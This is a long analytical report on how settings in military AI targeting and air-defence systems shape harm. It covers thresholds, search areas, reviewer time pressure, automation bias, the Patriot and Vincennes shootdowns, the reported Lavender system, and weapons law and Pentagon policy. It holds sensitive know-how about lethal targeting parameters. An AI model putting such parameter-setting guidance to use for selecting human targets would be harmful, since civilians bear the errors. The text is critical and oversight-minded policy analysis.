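Staff often approve settings one at a time, but the effects depend on the combination. A longer mission, for example, makes the information behind every other setting older. Suppose the staff chose the small area because they counted 200 civilian vehicles there at dawn. By noon a market has opened and there are 1,000. The looser threshold still finds 7.6 of the eight military vehicles, but it now also makes 10 false nominations, so the share of nominations that are correct drops from 79% to 43%. A two-hour mission would have ended before the market opened. The safe duration therefore depends on how quickly the place changes, and a mission in an empty desert may safely last days.

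A longer mission also gives the tool more chances to make mistakes. If it scans the large area ten times with the looser threshold and makes new mistakes each time, it will produce about 100 false nominations. If it misidentifies the same ten civilian trucks as military in every scan, only those ten will be falsely nominated, but their repeated appearance may make the evidence against them seem stronger than it is.

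A larger area is more likely to include conditions outside the ODD. Suppose each square on the map has a 5% chance of containing such a condition, such as ground fog. If the squares are independent, a mission over four of them has a 19% chance of meeting at least one, and a mission over 20 has a 64% chance. In practice, fog tends to cover neighbouring squares together, so a mission is less likely to meet any fog than if the squares were independent, but when it does, several squares are affected at once. The tool's 95% and 1% rates apply only inside the ODD, so the arithmetic that justified the threshold does not hold in those squares.

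The total harm that the settings allow depends on both the limit per attack and the number of attacks. If a commander permits 20 attacks, each with an estimate of up to one civilian death, the settings allow up to 20 expected deaths, though the screen may not show that total. The estimates can also be wrong. IAPS warns that decision-support systems built on the most advanced AI models could underestimate the harm an attack would do to civilians. Even if the estimates are right on average, the attacks that go ahead will do more harm on average than estimated, because an attack is more likely to pass the limit when its estimate is too low. Using the same outdated population data for all 20 attacks would bias every estimate in the same direction.

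A limit on the number of nominations can become a quota. If staff cap the list at ten and someone later asks why it has only four entries, an operator can fill it by lowering the threshold. Software that always returns the ten highest scores fills the list automatically, so in an area with no military vehicles it will nominate ten civilian ones.

### Reviewers under time pressure

The threshold and the area also determine how long a person can spend on each nomination. If one officer has an hour to review the nominations from the large area, the looser threshold leaves about three minutes for each, and the stricter one leaves nearly seven. So the setting that produces more false nominations also leaves less time to catch them. Software can increase the number of nominations much faster than a headquarters can add reviewers. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports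 that a US Army corps used AI to do targeting work with 20 people that had required 2,000 in 2003. If the output is the same, each person is now responsible for a hundred times as much.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested what happens when people have to check such advice quickly. In their second experiment, 316 members of the public spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but worse one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half the conditions had on-screen timers, including one that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle.

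When people saw the AI's advice before answering, time pressure cut their average time from 76 seconds to 41. People with a timer agreed with wrong or second-best advice 59% of the time, compared with 41% for people without one. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 74% compared with 77%. They also accepted more good advice, and people under time pressure without AI scored only 51%. An officer reviewing the list from the looser threshold might benefit less from agreeing quickly, since only about half of those nominations are correct.

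The order of steps also made a difference. Under time pressure, people who had to give their own answer before seeing the advice accepted wrong or second-best advice 44% of the time and took 55 seconds per puzzle. It is therefore worth testing whether a tool should show its label before or after the officer looks at the image, though showing it afterwards takes longer.

The evidence is mixed. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked in alternating blocks with and without timers, and the timers did not significantly increase agreement with bad advice. People kept working quickly after the timer was removed, which may have hidden the effect. This carryover would also be a concern in a headquarters, because officers who learn to review quickly during a crisis may keep doing so afterwards.

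Experts may respond differently from the public. For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), reports that the average error in those cases was 19.4 percentage points without time pressure and 27.8 with it. This comparison is based on few cases, because the experts switched to the AI's side of the diagnostic cut-off in only 67 of 560 estimates, and not all of those switches were harmful.

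Training may reduce overreliance on an algorithm's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target-identification task that members of the public had already done. The cadets were less likely than the public to over-rely on the advice. But the experiment did not vary the time available, and the cadets had volunteered for a 12-minute survey, so a trained officer in the tenth hour of a shift may behave differently.

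People are also more easily swayed by advice when they have little to check it against. In an experiment described by Lab Manager, participants controlled a simulated armed drone and saw eight photographs of possible targets for less than a second each. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024) reports that about two-thirds of people changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them. A unit that requires human confirmation should therefore set a minimum for the information and time the human gets.

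Probasco and colleagues advise matching the speed and number of decisions to the risk. Staff can start by working out how many nominations the reviewers can check. Two officers with an hour each can review 24 at five minutes per vehicle, so the area and threshold should produce fewer than 24 on a busy day. If the list grows beyond that, the unit can call in another officer, shrink the area or raise the threshold, but with a smaller area or a higher threshold the system will miss more military vehicles.

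### Defaults, units and undocumented settings

If nobody adjusts the settings in this way, the default determines what happens to nominations that nobody has time to review. Suppose a single officer needs five minutes per vehicle and so reviews only 12 of the 19 or 20 nominations on the looser threshold's list within an hour. That leaves seven or eight, about four of which are probably civilian. If the tool rejects unanswered nominations, the unit loses three or four military vehicles from its list. If it approves them, about four civilian vehicles go to the next stage unreviewed. One line of the configuration file sets this default. A more accurate model would make fewer errors but wouldn't change how the tool treats unanswered nominations.

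Mistaken units can cause errors of similar size. Suppose a staff officer who wants a search radius of 10 kilometres enters "10", but the software treats the value as nautical miles. A nautical mile is 1.852 kilometres, so the search area becomes 1.852², or about 3.4, times as large. If the intended circle held 8 military and 200 civilian vehicles, and the added area has the same density of civilian vehicles but no military ones, the tool scans about 690 civilian vehicles. The share of correct nominations drops from 79% to 53%. A threshold is even easier to get wrong. An officer who types "0.9" into a field for percentages sets the threshold to 0.9%, and the tool may nominate almost everything on the road.

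Some settings never appear on the screen. Software may merge two detections that are less than 30 metres apart, discard objects below a certain size or sharpen images before the model receives them. Each choice changes the results, and an engineer may have made it years earlier for a different camera. If the merging distance is too large, the software could treat a military truck and the bus beside it as one object with one label. An update can also reset a threshold to its factory value without notifying the unit.

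Test results therefore describe a model at particular settings. The US Department of Defense says that AI systems' configurations usually change quickly and that their outputs can be sensitive to small changes in input, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. A report that the tool is "95% accurate" gives a commander very little information unless it also states the threshold, the mix of vehicles and the software version used in the test.

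### Safeguards

Software can reject values that nobody has tested. If testers tried thresholds between 0.7 and 0.95, the on-screen control should stop at those limits, and the box for the radius should show its unit and reject impossible entries. The software should also check settings in combination, because an area and a threshold may together produce far more nominations than the officers can review, even when each is within its permitted range. For instance, it could reject settings that are likely to produce more than 24 nominations an hour.

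Many systems could let operators tighten a setting freely while requiring approval to loosen it, but designers have to work out which direction is safe. Raising the threshold protects civilians when a tool nominates targets, but endangers them when a tool marks hospitals to keep attacks away, because it will mark fewer hospitals. A stricter threshold on a ship's defensive gun may let a missile through. Commanders will sometimes have a good reason to go outside a locked range, so there should be a known procedure for it. Without one, somebody may bypass the lock and leave no record.

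Tests should include the edges of every range, since a system that works with mid-range settings may fail at the extremes. Eight parameters, each tested at only its lowest and highest values, give 256 combinations, few enough to simulate them all. Testers should also try mistakes that a tired officer might make, such as leaving a field blank or drawing a boundary that crosses itself. A mission that runs from 22:00 to 04:00 is a good test, because software that simply subtracts the start time from the end time will calculate a duration of minus 18 hours.

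Once settings are approved, a change log should record every later change, including those made by software updates, using values taken from the running system. Probasco and colleagues recommend routinely keeping records of how a decision-support system is used and how well it works, and making its deployment reversible. For settings, reversibility means keeping the last approved configuration so that the unit can restore it in one step. If false nominations suddenly double, an officer can check the log for a recent change to the threshold before looking for a new enemy tactic.

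The most direct safeguard is to preview the effect of a looser threshold before the commander approves it. The software could run the new threshold on yesterday's images and show that the list would grow from about 9 nominations to about 20, that roughly half would be civilian, and that each officer would have three minutes per vehicle instead of nearly seven. Yesterday's images may be a poor guide if a market opens today, so the preview should give the date and traffic count behind its figures. It should also show pictures of a few vehicles that would join the list, because an officer who can't interpret a threshold of 0.8 may still recognise a school bus.

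## What have parameter choices done in systems already used?

Armed forces rarely publish the settings their systems used in combat, so outsiders learn about them mostly from accidents and leaks. Official inquiries have examined two air defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. The evidence on Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, is more disputed. Patriot and Aegis followed rules written by engineers rather than learned from data, but people still had to choose what counted as a threat and how the software could respond.

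### Patriot in 2003

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. The software classifies a track (a moving object on the radar) partly by how it flies and by whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query to which friendly aircraft should reply with a code. Units can choose which codes to load and whether their launchers are on standby or ready to fire.

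Different people controlled Patriot's settings. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), which summarises a British inquiry, reports that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were based on the many types available worldwide. The US Army made automatic engagement the default mode in its 2002 guidance, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). The rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defence. The crew had little control over most of this, though they could still hold fire.

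*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the engagement logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned against this reliance in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody.

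Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. The crew got no reply to their IFF query, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The interceptor killed both airmen in the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had complied with their rules of engagement.

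The British inquiry found eight contributory factors, several of which were settings. The classification criteria were "very broad", and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. But the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. If the whole unit had lost power, it couldn't have answered in Mode 1 even if the battery had loaded the codes.

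The crew's training also mattered. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and its training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile, because the missile would have been aimed at the crew's own radar.

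After this accident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In April, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order caused a launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker, searching for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

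The launchers were kept on standby as a safeguard. Because nothing else prevented the automatic system from firing, a routine order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles wouldn't have prevented this, because the software had classified the false track as a ballistic missile. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode would have let the director prepare the launchers without firing, though crews would have had less time to stop a real ballistic missile.

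### What the American review found, and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Over 30 days, crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that crews had learned to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but not airspace full of friendly aircraft.

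Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low rate, about one in 20,000, but the enemy fired so few missiles that two of the 11 objects Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft. A detector with a low error rate can fill its list with civilian vehicles for the same reason. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown.

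The board also found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A rule that treats a missing reply as evidence of an enemy becomes more dangerous when friendly aircraft often fail to reply. Whoever sets such a rule therefore needs to know how often the equipment fails, as well as the enemy's characteristics.

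Accounts differ on which mode the crews were using. Hawley writes that the batteries were in automatic mode when they shot down the F/A-18, while Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different incidents. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado but doesn't name the mode. If a person confirmed that launch, changing the mode alone would not have saved the aircraft, because the crew trusted the label on the screen.

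Accounts also differ on who was to blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024), which includes the Patriot shootdowns among its four cases, attributes military accidents partly to flaws in how forces buy systems and develop software. The Defense Science Board's findings partly support this, because they include displays and software as well as training. Even a crew that had learned to question the system would have had to use those displays to do so.

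After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force first responded by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

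The Army also added oversight to its engagement decisions and taught crews to check the system's classifications, using examples like those of 2003. But Hawley found that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Tests of new Patriot software still produced similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

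### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis performs a similar task for US Navy ships, but its crew can automate each step separately using doctrine statements, which are stored rules for how the system responds to tracks that meet certain conditions. A hypothetical rule might be to fire at any track within 20 nautical miles that is flying towards the ship at more than 600 knots and hasn't answered an IFF query. An airliner cruising at 480 knots is too slow to meet this rule. If the crew lowered the speed threshold to 400 knots to catch slower missiles, an airliner with a broken transponder could meet the rule.

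The table compares the functions that Kahn and colleagues list for the two systems.

| Task | Aegis | Patriot | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a track | IFF doctrine sends the query; identification doctrine assigns a label | Automatic identification mode | Checking the label and deciding whether to engage |
| Remove apparent clutter, such as weather | Drop-track doctrine | None listed | Noticing that a real object has disappeared |
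| Pick out threats | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Starting each engagement |
| Fire | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Stopping an engagement |

The ship's captain, who is responsible for what the ship fires at, presumably decides which doctrine statements to use, though Kahn and colleagues don't describe the approval process. They report that several qualified sailors help identify a track and can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A rule approved in the morning may still be active when the ship enters busier airspace that afternoon.

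The best-known Aegis accident happened in July 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, its crew had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft before the ship fired.

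The settings therefore don't explain the Vincennes accident the way they help explain the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues don't identify which doctrine statements were active, and on their account, people overrode correct information. *Machine Failing* also includes the Vincennes among its cases, so it is still disputed whether the crew or the system's design deserves more of the blame. Displaying the right altitude isn't enough if a frightened crew can easily misread whether the aircraft is climbing or descending.

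### How much does the comparison show?

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army's policies favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy's favoured human ones. They conclude that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, which affects how much people trust it. The evidence for the Army is fairly strong because it includes written guidance that made automatic mode the default and an official review that criticised crews' trust in the software.

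There is less evidence about the Navy. Kahn and colleagues quote one training manual, from 1991, which warns sailors that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells them to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But it also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." That is close to the rule that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. The manual came out three years after the Vincennes accident, so it can't show what that ship's crew had learned.

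The two services also had different jobs. Patriot crews in 2003 were defending against ballistic missiles that left little time to decide, in airspace with thousands of friendly flights. The Vincennes was fighting a surface battle in 1988. Even with identical policies, the two services might have had different accidents.

The accidents also don't establish which approach is safer. The Patriot shootdowns killed three people and the Vincennes killed nearly 300, but the second toll was higher because the aircraft was a large airliner. A fair comparison would need the number of tracks each service's crews assessed, how many they misidentified and how often somebody caught the mistake. Kahn and colleagues don't claim that the Navy's approach is safer. Their evidence supports only the narrower claims that a service can change how its crews use a system without changing the system, and that accidents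 can happen when people have the final say.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023.

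According to these officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. It compared people's communications and other data with those of known militants. The army could choose the rating above which a person became a possible target, who counted as a militant in the training data, how thoroughly officers checked each name, and how many civilian deaths it would accept in an attack.

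The officers said the army approved the wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had a link to Hamas. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said superiors kept demanding more targets, so on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, he said, the list began to include police and civil defence workers.

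Even if this account is accurate, the 90% figure is hard to interpret. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 86% and 93%, so a list of 37,000 would include between about 2,600 and 5,200 people with no link to Hamas. The error rate would probably rise whenever officers lowered the threshold. The sample also reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, a much wider category than membership of its military wing, so a police officer who was not a fighter could count as a correct result.

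B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, 20 officers working eight hours a day could check 37,000 names in less than a day and a half. At ten minutes per name, they would need about 39 days.

The limit on civilian deaths reportedly depended on the target's rank. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Such a limit makes a wrong label more harmful. If Lavender marked a man because he had a militant's old phone, the army could accept the deaths of his family and neighbours in an attack with no military value.

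### What the Israeli military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, which +972 had given its material, the IDF called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed militants whom forces could attack. The table separates the main claims by their basis.

| Claim | Basis in +972's report | IDF statement to the Guardian |
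|---|---|---|
| The army had software that rated people by their similarity to known militants | Footage and slides of an officer's lecture, which +972 says it obtained; unnamed officers | Denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one |
| Officers lowered the threshold to get more targets | One unnamed officer | No direct answer |
| A sample found 90% accuracy | Unnamed officers | No direct answer |
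| The check took about 20 seconds | One unnamed officer | Directives require analysts to examine each target independently |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two unnamed officers | Commanders assess each attack individually, not by category |

The strongest evidence apart from the interviews is a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that the army had first used it in its May 2021 operation in Gaza. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he explained, adding that people make the final decisions. When +972 quoted him, it inserted the words "at which to attack a target" after "threshold". He could instead have meant a threshold for sending a name to an analyst, and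 he didn't call the software Lavender.

His description is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict whether somebody is a terrorist. The description shows that the army had a system of this general kind before the war and that people chose a threshold for it, but not which threshold they used in October 2023 or what happened to the people who scored above it.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that the two accounts partly overlap, because Lavender could be a database that software fills automatically under preset parameters. Calling it a database wouldn't settle the dispute, because a database can hold a rating for every person in it. On checking, the IDF cites its directives while the officers describe what they did, and both accounts could be true if staff ignored the rules under pressure. The accounts of civilian deaths are harder to reconcile,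 because a fixed allowance for junior militants would be the kind of category the IDF says it doesn't use.

Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts. The Guardian's coverage is weak corroboration, since +972 shared the same accounts with it. But six people with direct experience described a consistent process, including details that reflected badly on themselves. One of them defended the system, and B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. They don't seem to share a single grievance, but the figures they gave could still be wrong.

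Later reporting has focused on the limit for civilian deaths. In an article published by the NZ Herald, Steven Feldstein, who researches military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, said the IDF appeared to have lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties during the war. The IDF replied that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made targeting more accurate. A December 2024 New York Times investigation reportedly drew on the military order that set the limit. An order would be much firmer evidence of the limit than officers' memories, but it wouldn't confirm how Lavender worked.

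### What the cases share

In both the Tornado case and the reported use of Lavender, somebody defined the enemy broadly, and the people who made the final check had little time or information to correct mistakes. Patriot's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and Lavender's training data reportedly included people who weren't fighters. On the Vincennes, the information on the screens was right, but the crew got it wrong. In all three cases, human involvement failed to prevent the deaths. The crew of the Vincennes was under attack, the Patriot crew had a minute, and B. reportedly gave each name 20 seconds.

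These cases don show how much any single setting contributed. The British inquiry didn't rank its eight factors, and the Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of failure. The cases are also unrepresentative, because investigators and reporters study fatal incidents, while a threshold that worked well for ten years would leave almost no public record.

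The accidents also provide little evidence about the risks of stricter settings. Tighter criteria might have spared the Tornado, but they might also have led Patriot to let through a real anti-radiation missile of an unexpected type. A force with good records could estimate this trade-off by replaying its radar tracks under several sets of criteria, then counting the friendly aircraft each set would have spared and the enemy missiles it would have let through. It would need tracks from uneventful days as well as from the accidents, and a record of which settings were active at the time.

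## What limits do law and military policy require, and who may change them?

The law of war places its duties on states and people, not on machines. A commander who uses a weapon that selects its own targets therefore has to choose settings that keep the weapon within the rules that apply to any attack. The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts many of its basic rules as binding custom.

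### How the rules on attacks affect settings

Under the principle of distinction, a force may attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must also take precautions by doing everything feasible to verify a target, and by cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

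A loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, might circle until it detects the signal of a certain military radar and then dive at the radar. The principle of distinction limits which radars it may attack. If a nearby civilian airport uses a radar with a similar signal, the developers have to make the software tell the two apart, or the commander has to keep the airport out of the search area.

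Proportionality affects how the commander draws that area. Suppose the enemy radar is equally likely to be at any of three sites. At two of them, in open fields, an attack would probably kill no civilians. At the third, beside a block of flats, it would probably kill six. A commander who would reject an attack at the third site on its own should leave that site outside the area, even if the average of two deaths across the three sites might be acceptable for a valuable radar.

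The duty to cancel an attack affects how long the munition may search. If it has no radio link, nobody can call it off, so the commander needs a time limit short enough that a reason to cancel is unlikely to arise. If civilians arrive near the radar at random, on average once every five hours, the chance that some arrive during a two-hour search is 1 − e^(−2/5), or about 33%. For a 20-minute search, it is about 6%.

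The protocol doesn't set a maximum duration or area for such a weapon. Two careful commanders could therefore lawfully choose different limits for the same mission.

### What a weapons review has to know

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can't do this without knowing the circumstances in which the force plans to use the weapon. For the munition, they need to know which signals it attacks, how often it confuses them with other signals, what its warhead does to the surroundings and whether anyone can stop it after launch. They also need the approved ODD, because an error rate measured in an empty desert doesn't show how the munition would perform on a crowded coast.

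A legal review can approve a weapon with conditions, for example that it be used only in areas at least five kilometres from a civilian airport. Somebody then has to turn that condition into a setting, a warning on the screen or an instruction in the manual. Otherwise, the operator may never learn of it.

The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, so it can't establish that a particular attack is lawful. The protocol separately requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser who sees the munition's search area an hour before launch may know about a refugee camp that wasn't there when the reviewers assessed the weapon.

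Article 36 covers "means or methods of warfare" as well as weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes a decision-support system that nominates targets. If officers mostly accept its nominations, a software error can kill people much as a faulty weapon would, which is a good reason to review the system. But a broad reading would require a review of every map and database in a headquarters. A force could reasonably review tools that nominate targets and leave out those that plan fuel deliveries.

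### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing and training that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other relevant constraints, such as environmental ones, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't stay within these limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

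For the munition, this might mean a limit of 20 minutes and a circle two kilometres across. If the munition can't determine its position, it can't confirm that it is inside the circle, so it has to break off or signal an operator for instructions. Without a radio link it can only break off, and the developers need a tested fallback for that case.

This rule nearly makes a commander's intent a design requirement, but it concerns the bounds of an engagement more than its purpose. If friendly troops capture the radar ten minutes after launch and want to study it, the munition can still destroy it while staying within the time and area the commander chose.

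US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and critics dispute whether settings chosen beforehand can satisfy that. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The department's General Counsel coordinates on whether the weapon is legal.

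Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects instead of people. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship would normally qualify. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons. It therefore might not cover a planning tool that recommends targets, even though such a tool may influence more attacks than any single weapon.

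### Is the 2023 text still in force?

It is unclear whether this version still applied in December 2026. In June, President Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum released early that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline therefore fell in early September.

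A lack of public news about a replacement would prove little, because the Pentagon changed a related document, the US doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. Officials approved that revision in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the same Bloomberg report in English. The revision describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems.

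A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both claims can be true of current practice even if the doctrine describes a different future. The doctrine doesn't replace the directive, which governs how the department develops and approves weapons. A programme that relied on the directive's 2023 text in December 2026 would need to confirm with the department that it was still current.

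### When does a change need another review?

Under the 2023 directive, a modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls outside the original approval. In its December 2025 draft, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) similarly calls for a legal review of any change with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, or on its expected effects.

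Neither document gives a number for "substantially" or "significant", so each force has to decide which changes count. The table applies the tests to the imaginary munition.

| Change | What is new | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Staff choose a search time that testers have tried | Only the mission | The commander and legal adviser assess the attack |
| Staff want a search time twice as long as any tested | Older information and perhaps navigation errors | Test first, then check whether the legal review assumed a shorter time |
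| Developers extend the ODD from desert to coast | Civilian ships and their radars | New tests and a new legal review |
| An update changes how the software recognises signals | Possibly new mistakes | Retest, and review again if the mistakes could affect who is at risk |
| An update changes only the operator's screen | How people read the weapon's status | Test with operators, especially how quickly they can stop an attack |
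| The enemy puts a copy of the radar's signal on a hospital | Nothing in the software | Suspend use near hospitals and retest |

The last case shows a possible gap. The directive's test for another senior review concerns modified versions of a weapon, but here the munition hasn't changed. The Department of Defense separately requires monitoring to identify when changes in the operating environment call for more testing, so officials should still notice such a change. It is less clear whether they would also send an unmodified weapon back to the three senior approvers.

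Small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the rate of wrong identifications by 5%, no single update looks important, but the final rate is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times the original. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version with the version they approved, rather than with the previous version.

Frequent reviews cause delays, and a base without working defences is also in danger. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up approvals for defences against drones. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Once a system has passed a safety review for one use case, the armed services can review it again for that use only if a material change has introduced a new risk. They must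 also accept one another's existing test results and approvals.

Whether one military service may repeat another's safety review depends on what "use case" means. Suppose the Army clears a jammer for a remote desert base and the Air Force wants it for a base beside a city airport. If the use case is "defend a base against small drones", the Air Force can't repeat the review unless it shows that the move counts as a material change. If the use case includes the ODD, the city base is clearly a new use case. Services could quickly adopt each other's approvals without the risk of using a system in unreviewed conditions if every approval stated the conditions it covered. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued counter-drone guidance in November, so staff also need to check which copy they have.

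### British, Australian and NATO policy

British policy emphasises the ODD more, through the Ministry of Defence's rules on approved ODDs. The ministry's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, says the UK opposes weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be supervision during an attack or setting the weapon's operating parameters beforehand.

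In 2019, Australia told the UN expert group that its approach was a "system of control". The controls begin with design, testing and legal review, continue through training and the choice of limits for an operation, and end with an evaluation after use. One layer may catch an error in another, but having several layers can also encourage each group to assume that somebody else has checked, especially when the layers are years apart.

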